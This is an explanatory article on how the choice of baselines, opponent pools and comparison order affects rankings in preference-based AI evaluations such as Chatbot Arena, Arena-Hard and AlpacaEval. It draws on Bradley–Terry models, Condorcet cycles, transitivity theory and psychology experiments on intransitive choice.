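# How the choice of comparison baselines decides who wins preference-based AI evaluations

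## What is a preference-based evaluation, and where does a baseline enter it?

A preference-based evaluation ranks AI systems by showing a judge two answers to the same request and recording which one the judge prefers. Developers rely on it for open-ended work, such as writing a scene for a novel, because a program can't mark that against an answer key as it would a multiple-choice exam. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) explains that it turned to pairwise comparison because it is very hard to write a program that grades such answers. Asking people for marks out of ten does not help much, because people who think equally well of an answer may give it different marks. A later paper also titled *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) therefore asked people only which of two answers was better.

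The judge can be a person or, much more cheaply, another language model. It compares two answers without measuring how good either one is on its own, so someone has to choose what to compare a system with before it can be scored. Often every system is compared with the same opponent, which researchers call the baseline, anchor, or reference model. Otherwise the opponents come from a pool, the set of systems whose comparisons enter the ranking.

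### One comparison from start to finish

The best-known example with human judges is Chatbot Arena, a public website that began as a research project at UC Berkeley in 2023 and was renamed Arena in January 2026. A visitor types any prompt and sees two answers side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation with both models, then votes for A or B, calls it a tie, or marks both answers as bad. The models' names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast once the names are visible do not count. Chiang and colleagues also filtered out conversations that mentioned the name of a model or its maker.

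All this keeps a system's reputation out of the verdict, but it doesn't affect which systems are paired. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the platform, not the visitor, chooses the two systems and changes the odds of drawing each one as systems are added or removed.

Arena-Hard, an automated benchmark, replaces the visitor with a language model. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, picked 500 demanding prompts out of 200,000 that people had typed into Chatbot Arena. The benchmark compares each system's answers with those of GPT-4-0314, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, instead of drawing opponents at random. For each prompt, the judge, for instance GPT-4 Turbo, first writes its own solution and then marks on a five-point scale how strongly it prefers one answer to the other. It sees every pair twice,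 with the order swapped, because model judges tend to favour an answer for its position. Evaluating a system therefore takes 1,000 judgments and costs about $20.

### Win rate against one baseline

The simplest way to turn such verdicts into a ranking is to count. The win rate of a system $m$ against a baseline $b$ is the share of comparisons that $m$ wins, with a tie counting as half:

$$\text{win rate}(m,b) = 100 \times \frac{\text{wins} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

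AlpacaEval, another automated benchmark, works this way on 805 instructions. Its current judge returns the probability that it prefers the system's answer, rather than a verdict, and the win rate is the average of those probabilities. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) note in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that the win rate is easy to interpret because a baseline scores exactly 50% against itself and swapping the two sides turns a score of $x$ into $100 - x$.

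A win rate describes how a system did against one baseline, so it can't be interpreted without knowing what that baseline was. A system that "wins 80%" may have beaten the best model available or one that everybody abandoned two years ago. On AlpacaEval's first leaderboard, where the baseline was an older OpenAI model called text-davinci-003, GPT-4 scored 95.3%, according to the documentation of *AlpacaEval*. The developers later switched the baseline to GPT-4 Turbo, and GPT-4 scored 23.6% against it. They also changed the judge from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo at the same time, so not all of the drop comes from the stronger baseline, though most of it surely does. Alpaca 7B, a small early chatbot, scored 26.5% on the old leaderboard, so anyone who compared only that percentage with GPT-4's 23.6% on the new one would rank Alpaca 7B higher.

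Naming the baseline model may not be enough to identify the baseline, which is a particular set of answers produced by a particular version of the model under a particular instruction. Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible and compared the results with its ordinary answers, which serve as the AlpacaEval baseline. The detailed answers had a win rate of 64.3%. When they asked for concise answers, the win rate was 22.9%. Their statistical correction for length narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6% but did not eliminate it.

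### Average win rate over a pool

A system can also be scored by its average result against many opponents. There are two ways to compute that average, so this is not necessarily safer than relying on one baseline.

Suppose a system beats a weak opponent 80% of the time and a strong one 40% of the time. If 90 of its 100 comparisons are against the weak opponent and 10 are against the strong one, it wins 76% of them. If those numbers are swapped, the same system wins 44%. Weighting the two opponents equally gives 60% in both cases.

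*3D GameDev Arena* (2026), in which people play two browser games built by competing coding agents and vote for the better one, reports both kinds of figure. "Raw Win" is the plain share of comparisons won. The other figure is the expected win rate against an average opponent, which adjusts for the strength of the opponents each agent actually met. (A vote of "both bad" counts as half a win for each side, exactly like a tie. So the one button with which a judge can say something about absolute quality has no such effect on the score.)

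To estimate the win rate between two AI systems that have rarely or never been compared directly, evaluators need a statistical model of how results against different opponents relate to each other.

### Bradley–Terry scores and Elo points

The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system one number for its strength. If $\beta_a$ and $\beta_b$ are the scores of systems $a$ and $b$, then

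$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_a - \beta_b)}}$$

When the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and it rises towards 100% as $a$'s score increases relative to the other. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded verdicts most probable. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction, and the zero point is arbitrary.

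The Bradley–Terry model can rank systems that judges never compared directly. Suppose A beats B in 60% of comparisons and B beats C in 60%, which are odds of 3 to 2 in each case. The model multiplies these odds to get 9 to 4, and so predicts that A would beat C about 69% of the time. This prediction depends on an assumption about judges' preferences that can be false, most clearly when they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

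Leaderboards usually print the scores as Elo points, a scale borrowed from chess:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_b - R_a)/400}}$$

A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1. The two formulas agree when one unit of $\beta$ equals about 174 Elo points. Arena also adds 1,000 to bring its scores into the range familiar from chess. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil call the whole transformation "purely cosmetic" in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*.

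On the text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on November 22, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 1,527 points, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had 1,458. With a 69-point lead, Gemini should win about 60% of comparisons between the two, since $1/(1 + 10^{-69/400}) \approx 0.598$. The top 15 models were within 34 points of each other, so the first should beat the fifteenth about 55% of the time. The first led the second by 7 points and should beat it about 51% of the time.

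LMSYS, the research organisation that ran Chatbot Arena, at first rated models with the method chess federations use. That method adjusts both players' ratings after every game and so gives recent games more weight, which suits players who improve. Most language models do not change once released, and LMSYS had the full record of votes, so it switched to a Bradley–Terry fit, in which the order of the games does not matter. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that the rankings came out almost the same, with better estimates of the uncertainty.

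If the Bradley–Terry formula held exactly, the gap between two systems would be the same whichever baseline they had both faced. AlpacaEval's two leaderboards allow a rough check. The old win rates of GPT-4 and Alpaca 7B imply a gap of about 700 Elo points, while the new ones, 23.6% and 2.6%, imply a gap of about 425. We can't attribute the whole difference to the baseline because the judge also changed, and particularly because the new judge reports probabilities. But the formula alone clearly can't be relied on to convert a win rate against one opponent into a win rate against another.

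Fitting a Bradley–Terry model doesn't remove a benchmark's dependence on its baseline either. Li and colleagues fit one to Arena-Hard, where every comparison is against GPT-4-0314. The fit therefore depends only on the win rates against GPT-4-0314, so it ranks the systems in the same order as those win rates do.

### Why use a fixed baseline at all?

The main reason to use a baseline is that it requires far fewer comparisons. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 systems on 750 prompts. Pairing every system with every other takes 22 × 21 / 2 = 231 pairings, or 173,250 comparisons for each judge. If one of the 22 is the baseline, the other 21 need one pairing each, or 15,750 comparisons. (The paper gives 16,500 because it multiplies by all 22.) Doubling the number of systems roughly quadruples the comparisons needed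 to pair them all, but only roughly doubles those needed with a baseline.

The saving matters most to a developer testing a new model. In a round robin, where every system is compared with every other, a new model needs one pairing for each system already on the leaderboard (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*). The hundredth model therefore needs 99 pairings, rather than the one it would need with a fixed baseline. At Arena-Hard's price, the round robin would cost roughly $2,000 and the single pairing $20, and a team tuning a model may want to run the test every day.

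A fixed baseline also keeps existing scores from changing when a new system joins the leaderboard. Dubois and colleagues fit their length correction separately for each system partly for this reason. When systems are compared with one another in a pool, a new system adds comparisons that can change every system's score.

A full round robin is hardly possible with human judges. Arena's November leaderboard drew on 9,241,799 votes for 427 systems, which form 90,951 pairs. Spread evenly, the votes would come to about a hundred per pair, enough to estimate each win rate only to within about ten percentage points either way. The votes cannot be spread evenly, because many of the older systems left the site before the newer ones existed. Arena therefore has to use Bradley–Terry to estimate the missing win rates.

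### Where someone's choice enters

Whoever runs a preference-based evaluation makes up to three decisions about what each system is compared against: which system to use as a fixed baseline, which systems to include in the pool, and how often to compare each pair.

The fixed baseline is at least easy to see. A reader who knows that AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo can take that into account.

The make-up of the pool is harder to account for, because a Bradley–Terry score looks like a property of the system. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* describes it more carefully, as a score based on match-ups against the other models in the pool. In 2023, LMSYS found that the March version of GPT-4 scored 49 points above the June version that had replaced it, a lead that corresponds to winning about 57% of comparisons. Voters may have preferred the older version, but it had also left the site in June and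 had never faced the systems that arrived after July. LMSYS listed this as a possible source of unfairness, along with a change in who was voting. It then put the old version back and collected 1,000 new votes, and the version's win rates held up. The pool was therefore probably not the cause in this case, but LMSYS had to run new comparisons to find out.

How often each pair meets is the least visible of the three. Zheng and colleagues began by matching systems they expected to be close, then switched to drawing pairs evenly, and added another system towards the end of the first week. Later the platform concentrated votes on systems of similar strength, where the outcome was most uncertain. Such a schedule directly affects a system's raw share of wins, as in the made-up example above. It would affect only the precision of Bradley–Terry scores if the formula described the judges perfectly.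 When it doesn't, the fitted scores are a compromise between pairs whose results imply different scores, and pairs with more votes have more influence. Chiang and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to votes on pairs the platform was less likely to draw, so that the scores estimate what an even schedule would have produced. This correction can't help with two systems that never met, because there are no votes to reweight.

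## Why can the same judgments produce different winners?

Even if judges compared every pair of systems thousands of times and never contradicted themselves, two evaluators could name different winners from the same results, because there is more than one sensible way to turn pairwise results into a single ranking. Voting theorists have studied this problem since the eighteenth century, with candidates or policies in place of AI systems.

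### Three systems in a circle

In a hypothetical evaluation, judges compare three systems, A, B and C, on three equally common types of prompt. On coding prompts they rank A first, then B, then C. On letters they rank B first, then C, then A. On poems they rank C first, then A, then B.

A therefore beats B on coding and poems, which is two prompts in three, or 67%. B beats C by the same margin thanks to coding and letters, and C beats A thanks to letters and poems. Since a baseline always scores 50% against itself, the three possible benchmarks look like this:

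| Baseline | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 33% | 67% | C |
| B | 67% | 50% | 33% | A |
| C | 33% | 67% | 50% | B |

An evaluator can make A win by choosing B as the baseline, without reporting any false numbers.

This pattern is a Condorcet cycle, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785. The judges' preferences on each prompt form a consistent ranking, and the cycle appears only when someone adds up the results across prompts. More careful judges wouldn't remove the cycle, though a different mix of prompts might.

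Averaging over opponents doesn't produce a winner either. Each system beats one rival 67% of the time and the other 33%, so in a round robin all three average 50%. A Bradley–Terry model fit to those votes gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, though every pair actually splits 67–33. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this for reward models, which developers use to train chatbots towards what people prefer. A reward model gives each answer a single score, and these scores can match the majority's choice between every two answers if and only if those choices contain no cycle.

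In voting theory, a Condorcet winner is a system that beats every other in head-to-head majority comparisons. The circle above has none. Liu and colleagues also calculate how likely a Condorcet winner is among $n$ answers to one prompt, if three people rank the answers partly at random and no answer is a runaway favourite. The probability falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so with a hundred times as many answers it is about a tenth as large. That result depends on the assumed randomness, and only data can show how often real judgments of AI systems form cycles. Baselines can also disagree when there is no cycle.

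### A disagreement without a cycle

Now suppose A beats B in 55% of comparisons and C in 60%, and B beats C in 80%. A is the Condorcet winner, and the head-to-head results all fit the order A, B, C.

| Baseline | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 45% | 40% | A |
| B | 55% | 50% | 20% | A |
| C | 60% | 80% | 50% | B |

With C as the baseline, B leads A by 20 points, although A wins when the two meet.

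Perfectly consistent judges can produce these figures too. Suppose that, out of 100 prompts, they rank the systems in the order A, B, C on 35; B, A, C on 25; B, C, A on 20; and C, A, B on the other 20. Then A ranks above B on 35 + 20 = 55 prompts, A above C on 35 + 25 = 60, and B above C on 35 + 25 + 20 = 80.

On most of these prompts the comparison with C can't tell A and B apart. On 60 of them both beat C, and on 20 both lose to it. The only prompts that separate the two are the 20 on which C's answer falls between theirs, and B happens to be better on all of those. In general, when judges only pick a winner,

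$$\text{win rate}(B,C) - \text{win rate}(A,C) = \Pr(B \succ C \succ A) - \Pr(A \succ C \succ B)$$

where $\succ$ means "ranks above" and each probability is a share of prompts. A's narrow lead over B comes partly from the 20 prompts on which C beats both, and the benchmark simply counts those as a loss for each. A judge who also marks how strongly it prefers an answer, as Arena-Hard's does, can recover some of that lost information.

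A bigger pool doesn't necessarily restore the head-to-head order. Averaged over both rivals, B scores 62.5% and A 57.5%.

B's first place isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone choosing between A and B should look at the 55%, but someone who already uses C and wants the replacement that most often improves on it should pick B. The problem arises when a leaderboard reports win rates against a baseline like C and people read them as direct comparisons between the ranked models.

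### When does every baseline give the same order?

The psychologists Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo worked out the exact condition in *Substitutability and Similarity in Binary Choices* (1969). In *Representation of Binary Choice Probabilities. Part I*, Ryan (2016) restates their theorem and shows that it also covers pairs in which one side always wins.

Write $P(A,B)$ for the share of comparisons that A wins against B. The condition is the strict form of strong stochastic transitivity. For any three systems, if $P(A,B)$ and $P(B,C)$ are both at least one half, then

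$$P(A,C) \ge \max\{P(A,B),\,P(B,C)\}$$

and if both are more than one half, $P(A,C)$ must be strictly larger than either of them. All baselines give the same order, ties included, exactly when this holds for every three systems.

It is fairly easy to see why the condition is enough. Let A beat B, and choose any baseline C. If B beats C, the condition puts A's win rate against C above B's. If C beats A, then C must beat B by even more, so A again has the higher win rate. The only other possibility is that A at least holds its own against C while B does no better than even, and then A is ahead too. (If both of those are ties, the condition fails, because A would have to win at least as often against C as it does against B.)

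The argument in the other direction uses the fact that a baseline scores 50% against itself. Suppose A beats B and B beats C. A then ranks above B when B is the baseline. If all baselines agree, A must also rank above B when C is the baseline, so $P(A,C) > P(B,C)$. Similarly, B ranks above C when C is the baseline, so B must also rank above C when A is the baseline. This means A beats C more often than it beats B, so $P(A,C) > P(A,B)$. These two inequalities together are the condition.

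The second example fails this requirement. A beats B, and B beats C 80% of the time, so A would have to beat C more than 80% of the time, but it does so only 60% of the time.

The term "strong stochastic transitivity" has two meanings. Tversky and Russo used it for the strict condition, but Ryan notes that most authors use it for the version without the strict part. Aldous and Kolesnik (2018), in *To stay discovered*, link that ordinary version to a single ordering in which a higher system never has a lower win rate than a lower one against the same opponent. Two baselines then can't put the same pair of systems in opposite orders, but one can show a tie where the other shows a gap. Suppose the best of three systems beats each of the others 67% of the time, and the second beats the third 67% of the time. With the best system as the baseline, the other two tie at 33%. In practice, a tie is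 more likely when the baseline is very weak. If it loses every comparison, all its opponents have a 100% win rate, however much they differ.

He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, arrange the possible conditions from weakest to strongest. For a benchmark they mean the following:

| Condition | If A beats B and B beats C, A must beat C ... | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Weak transitivity | more than half the time | No cycles |
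| Moderate transitivity | more often than the smaller of the two rates, unless all three are equal | No cycles, and a tighter limit on A's result against C |
| Strong transitivity, strict form | more often than the larger of the two rates | The same order under every baseline |
| Bradley–Terry | at the rate that comes from multiplying the odds | The same order and the same score gaps under every baseline |

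The 55/60/80 example meets the conditions in the top two rows and fails the others. Under Bradley–Terry, odds of 11 to 9 and 4 to 1 would multiply to 44 to 9, so A would beat C 83% of the time.

Even weak transitivity lets readers rank some pairs of systems on a leaderboard with a fixed baseline. If A scores above 50% and B scores below 50%, then A beats the baseline and the baseline beats B, so A must beat B. Weak transitivity doesn't determine the winner when both systems are on the same side of 50%, and on a leaderboard with an old baseline, nearly all the interesting systems are.

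The statistical models behind many rankings assume the strong condition. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) requires it, then concentrates on models in which the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two scores. A leaderboard built this way shows consistent scores and predicted win rates even if the votes violate the condition. To see a violation, a reader has to look at the raw results for each pair.

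### Why the condition fails so easily

The condition would be natural if systems differed only in their position on a single scale of quality. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains it by noting that the distance between A and C has to be at least as large as that between A and B or between B and C. But answers to open-ended prompts differ in many ways at once, and some differences are much easier to judge than others.

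In an old example, which He and Natenzon trace to the statistician L. J. Savage and the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, a child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shop owner then brings out a second bicycle, identical except for minor improvements such as a bell. The child immediately prefers it to the plain bicycle, but still can't choose between it and the pony. With the plain bicycle as the baseline, the better bicycle scores close to 100% and the pony 50%. With the pony as the baseline, both bicycles score about 50%. Similarly, a developer who fixes a few small faults in a model could see it win almost every comparison with the previous version, while its win rate against a competitor's model hardly changes.

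Tversky and Russo found the same effect in an experiment where the right answer was known. They showed inmates at a Michigan prison pairs of rectangles and asked which was larger. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas. The inmates picked the larger one 85% of the time when the other rectangle had a similar shape, but only 67% when the shapes were quite different. If the larger rectangle is the baseline, the other two score 15% and 33%, even though they are the same size and the inmates split evenly between them when they saw the two together.

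Female túngara frogs, which choose mates by their calls, showed preferences close to the 55/60/80 pattern in a study by Amanda Lea and Michael Ryan, cited by He and Natenzon. The frogs chose call B over call A in 63% of trials, A over C in 84%, and B over C in 69%. B is the Condorcet winner, but A comes first when C is the baseline, at 84% to 69%. A 1992 review of research on choice found that strong transitivity failed frequently, while the weak and moderate conditions usually held.

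He and Natenzon describe such choices with a formula that divides the difference in value by the distance between the options:

$$P(A,B) = F\!\left(\frac{u_A - u_B}{d(A,B)}\right)$$

Here $u$ is an option's value, $d$ measures how different the two options are, and $F$ turns the result into a probability, with larger inputs giving larger probabilities. The same difference in value therefore produces a clearer verdict when the options are more alike. They prove that this formula can fit a set of pairwise choices if and only if the choices satisfy moderate transitivity. It can fit the 55/60/80 example, but only if B is more similar to C than A is.

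If judges of AI answers behave like this, resemblance to the baseline will push a system's score further from 50%. Of two equally good systems that are both slightly better than the baseline, the one that answers in the baseline's style will beat it more often. If both are slightly worse, that system will lose more often, like the rectangle that scored 15%.

### What an agenda can do

Committees run into the same problem when they vote on options two at a time. In the usual procedure, the first two options on the agenda face each other, the winner meets the third, and so on until one is left. Suppose a committee has the circular preferences from the first example. If A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B meets C first, A wins overall, and if C meets A first, B does. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore choose the winner by putting it last.

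The political scientist Richard McKelvey described an extreme case of this in 1976. In his model, policies are points on a map with two or more dimensions, such as the tax rate and the defence budget, and each voter prefers whichever policy is closer to their favourite point. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) summarises the result: unless some point is unbeaten by all others, which is very unlikely, a chain of majority votes can lead from any point on the map to any other.

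The blog post *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting* illustrates the method with five voters. Each new proposal is a little closer than the current policy to the favourite points of three voters, who vote it through. The next proposal appeals to a different group of three. After enough rounds, the policy can end up far from all five voters' favourite points.

*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result to much more general preferences. An agenda can even lead to a policy that is worse for everyone than some alternative.

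McKelvey's theorem is about what is possible, and Feld and colleagues list several reasons why a real chair has less power. The chair has to know every voter's preferences, and voters have to respond to tiny differences. If the rules put the existing policy last on the agenda, only something that beats it directly can replace it. When the voters' favourite points are spread fairly evenly around a centre, moving the outcome far from that centre takes an impractical number of votes. Voters who know the whole agenda can also vote strategically, which a judge who sees two unnamed answers can't do. The theorem doesn't transfer directly to AI evaluation, because an evaluator has a finite list of systems rather than a continuous map of options. But the order of comparisons still matters with only three systems if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

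In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), Charles Plott and Michael Levine recount a chance to try agenda-setting on a real group, a large flying club they belonged to. The club was about to vote on the aircraft for its fleet, and Plott and Levine had preferences of their own. Earlier meetings had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, but members disagreed strongly about those that remained. The club would meet only once to decide, by majority vote.

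Their model covers both how an agenda groups the options and the order of the votes. A club might, for example, settle the number of aircraft before discussing the types, or the other way round. In *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions*, the working paper behind the article, Levine and Plott (1975) support the model with results from a real application and several series of experiments. They conclude that the grouping is a major factor in what a group chooses, and that its influence is systematic enough to model mathematically. In the 1978 article, they write that controlling the agenda appears to be enough to control the decision in some circumstances, but that the limits of those circumstances were still unknown.

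### How the draw decides a knockout

In a knockout tournament, as in a voting agenda, the order of comparisons can determine the winner. With three systems, one sits out the first round and then meets the winner of the other two. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, and a large set of prompts decides each match, the system that sits out always wins the tournament.

A Condorcet winner is safe from the draw under those rules, because it wins every match it plays. It is no longer safe if a single comparison decides each match. These are the chances of winning the tournament for the three systems in the 55/60/80 example:

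| Sits out the first round | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 56% | 36% | 8% |
| B | 33% | 59% | 8% |
| C | 33% | 36% | 31% |

For instance, when A sits out the first round, it meets B with probability 80% and C with probability 20%, so its chance of winning the tournament is 0.80 × 0.55 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 56%. B is the most likely champion under two of the three draws, even though A beats B 55% of the time. C's chances range from 8% to 31%, depending only on the draw.

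### Elo ratings and the order of matches

AI evaluation once had a close counterpart to these order effects. The chess-style Elo method that LMSYS first used for Chatbot Arena updates the ratings after every match:

$$R'_A = R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

$S_A$ is 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses, $E_A$ is A's chance of winning according to the current ratings, and $K$ sets the size of the rating change. Suppose A and B both start at 1400, $K$ is 16, and each wins once. If A wins first, it gains 8 points and becomes the slight favourite, so it loses a little more than 8 points when B wins the second match. B then finishes about 0.7 points ahead. If B wins first, A finishes ahead by the same amount.

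That gap is tiny, but it grows when hundreds of close matches fall in an unlucky order. In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 matches between two systems, then reshuffled the same results up to 10,000 times and recalculated the ratings for each order. The ratings were stable when the better system had at least a 60% chance of winning each match, but when its chance was close to 50%, a single order could put the weaker system ahead, especially with a large $K$. Averaging the ratings over at least 100 orders largely removed this instability.

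Close contests like that do occur with human judges. In the verdicts that Boubdir and colleagues used to check their simulations, the 7-billion-parameter version of the Dolly model beat the 12-billion-parameter version by 51% to 49%.

One of their three-system simulations shows a different problem. A beat B with a probability of 75%, B beat C with a probability of 51%, and A never met C. With $K = 1$, the ratings averaged over 100 orders still wrongly placed C above B, at 1361 to 1343. With $K = 16$, B came out ahead, at 1341 to 1333. The ratings probably moved too slowly with $K = 1$. B's rating fell quickly because it kept losing to A. C never had to play A, so its rating could fall only through its matches with B, and the matches ran out before it had fallen far enough.

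Chatbot Arena solved this problem by switching to a Bradley–Terry fit. But the switch doesn't resolve the conflict in the 55/60/80 example, because that conflict is in the win rates themselves.

### A committee eliminates options, a benchmark scores them

A committee votes until one option is left, and the order of the agenda determines which votes take place. A benchmark instead scores every system, and the losing systems remain available. If an evaluator publishes the systems' answers, anyone can repeat the test with another baseline, which is much easier than reversing a committee's decision after it has been carried out.

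But scoring also gives the evaluator a power that a committee chair lacks. When a committee takes honest majority votes on two options at a time, the chair can't stop a Condorcet winner on the agenda from winning, because it beats every other option. In the 55/60/80 example, A would win under any such agenda. An evaluator, however, can put A in second place by choosing C as the baseline, because the ranking then depends only on how often A and B each beat C.

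## Do people's pairwise judgments of AI answers really run in circles?

A cycle can arise in two ways. In an individual cycle, one person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which can happen when they pay attention to different things in different pairs. In a majority cycle, each person is consistent but their combined votes form a cycle, as in the earlier example with coding prompts, letters and poems. Clearer instructions or more time might eliminate individual cycles, but majority cycles can persist however careful the judges are.

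Psychologists have looked for cycles in individual people's preferences since the 1950s, often by asking them to choose between gambles. The evidence about AI answers comes mostly from pooled votes, which can't distinguish cycles in one person's judgments from cycles that appear only when different people's votes are combined.

### Can one person's choices go in a circle?

Suppose someone judges chatbot answers by accuracy first, but overlooks a difference of one factual error. When two answers seem equally accurate, they pick the better-written one. Answer X has four errors and reads best, Y has three errors and reads less well, and Z has two errors and reads worst. This person picks X over Y and Y over Z for the writing, but Z over X for accuracy, because they notice a difference of two errors.

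In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) tested whether people choose this way. He built five gambles that ran in equal steps from a 7-in-24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of winning $4.00, so the average return rose from $1.46 to $1.83 as the payoff fell. Each gamble's card gave the payoff in figures but showed the chance only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. Tversky expected some people to choose the higher payoff when the gambles were neighbours and the better chance when they were far apart in the series.

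He screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight whose first choices hinted at this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each student chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in so that they wouldn't remember their earlier answers. Six of the eight made circular choices. One student took the higher payoff in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbouring gambles, but took the $4.00 gamble in 85% of choices between the two extremes. Another student described the rule almost exactly in an interview afterwards but, when asked whether it could lead to circular choices, replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

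A second experiment was closer to judging answers. Students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky again selected the students likely to choose in circles, 15 out of 36, and designed sets of applicants around the difference in intellectual ability that each student tended to ignore. About 31% of the triples in their choices were circular, whereas random variation around consistent preferences would have produced about 20%. None of the students had noticed, and a few emphatically denied that their choices were circular and asked to see the record.

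Because Tversky selected both the people and the options, these experiments show that one person's choices can run in circles, but not how common this is. Circles were more likely when neighbouring options were hard to tell apart on one of the features that mattered. When he tried three sets of gambles on 36 new students, 13 showed the circular pattern with the original set, but only 6 did when he widened the steps in probability.

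Tversky also worked out which ways of comparing options can produce a cycle. If people give each option an overall value and then compare the values, a cycle is impossible. If they instead compare the options on three or more attributes, one at a time, and add up the differences, cycles are impossible only if every difference counts in proportion to its size, so that a gap of four errors counts exactly four times as much as a gap of one. Seeing two AI answers side by side probably encourages people to compare them attribute by attribute.

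### Changing your mind is not the same as going in a circle

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that Tversky and many later researchers mistook ordinary variation for circular preferences. In their example, a student lets his adviser choose between two meeting places three times a week. Over time, she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two times in three. She does this because she teaches in a different building on each of the three days and always picks the nearer place. Her ranking on any given day is consistent, but adding up the days produces a majority cycle in one person's choices.

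Their alternative test assumes that a person has some consistent ranking at every moment, though the ranking may change from one moment to the next. In that case, any three options must satisfy

$$P(A,B) + P(B,C) - P(A,C) \le 1$$

Someone who chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time prefers B to A or C to B at most 20% of the time. The rest of the time they must rank A above C, so they have to choose A over C at least 80% of the time. A person who does so only 70% of the time fails the test, even though their majority choices contain no cycle. The adviser passes, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 is exactly 1.

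Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to 107 data sets that pooled choices across people, many of them from studies looking for intransitivity. Twelve broke the limit, but only four by a statistically significant margin, about as many as chance would produce. The researchers put limited weight on this result because the test assumes independent choices, and in some studies people could go back and change earlier ones.

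Tversky's significance test was also flawed. It rejected weak transitivity for five of the eight students, but it used a distribution that doesn't apply when the hypothesis is a set of inequalities. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne corrected this in 1985 and found that only one violation remained significant. Regenwetter and colleagues found over 600 citations of Tversky in the 20 years before 2011, but fewer than 25 of the correction.

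A Bayesian reanalysis in 2005 again favoured Tversky's interpretation, though it did not consider a model in which people switch between consistent rankings. Passing the inequality test doesn't prove that a person is consistent. Someone whose preferences go round the circle in one direction half the time and in the other direction the rest of the time would choose each option in a pair 50% of the time and pass easily, despite never having a consistent ranking.

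Later work has not settled the matter. According to *Risky decision making* (2016), the evidence that Tversky and some later researchers presented for systematic intransitivity was not decisive. But Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, found that cycles could be the most common pattern on lotteries designed to produce them. They started from the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox. For example, one lottery pays 2, 4 or 9, a second pays 1, 6 or 8, and a third pays 3, 5 or 7, with each amount equally likely. The first pays more than the second in 5 cases out of 9, and the same odds favor the second over the third and the third over the first. Anyone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a circle.

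If the quality of three AI systems' answers varied like these payouts, a perfect judge who scored every answer on a single scale would still find that each system beat the next 56% of the time, and that the last beat the first just as often. So systems can beat each other in a cycle even when the judges are consistent and agree with one another.

### When do majority cycles become likely?

Liu and colleagues exclude individual cycles by assumption and ask how often majorities go in circles anyway. In their model, each of $m$ people, with $m$ at least three, independently draws a strict ranking of $n$ answers to the same prompt. The probability of at least one majority cycle is then at least

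$$1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. As the number of answers grows, a cycle becomes almost certain.

In the simplest case, three people each rank three answers at random. Their majority preferences form a cycle only if one person ranks the answers ABC, another BCA and the third CAB, or if they hold the three reversed rankings. That covers 12 of the 216 combinations, or one in 18. With 300 answers, there are 100 separate groups of three, so the probability that at least one group forms a cycle is $1-(17/18)^{100}$, about 99.7%. Counting groups that share answers makes a cycle even more likely.

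The theorem still holds when some answers are more popular than others, as long as there is a fixed limit on how much more popular they can be. Each answer then has a weight $\lambda$, and a randomly chosen person prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ with probability $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. If enough people voted, the majority would always prefer the answer with the larger weight, so there would be no cycles unless some weights were equal. The theorem therefore depends on keeping the panel small while the number of answers grows, because the cycles come from chance in which people are asked.

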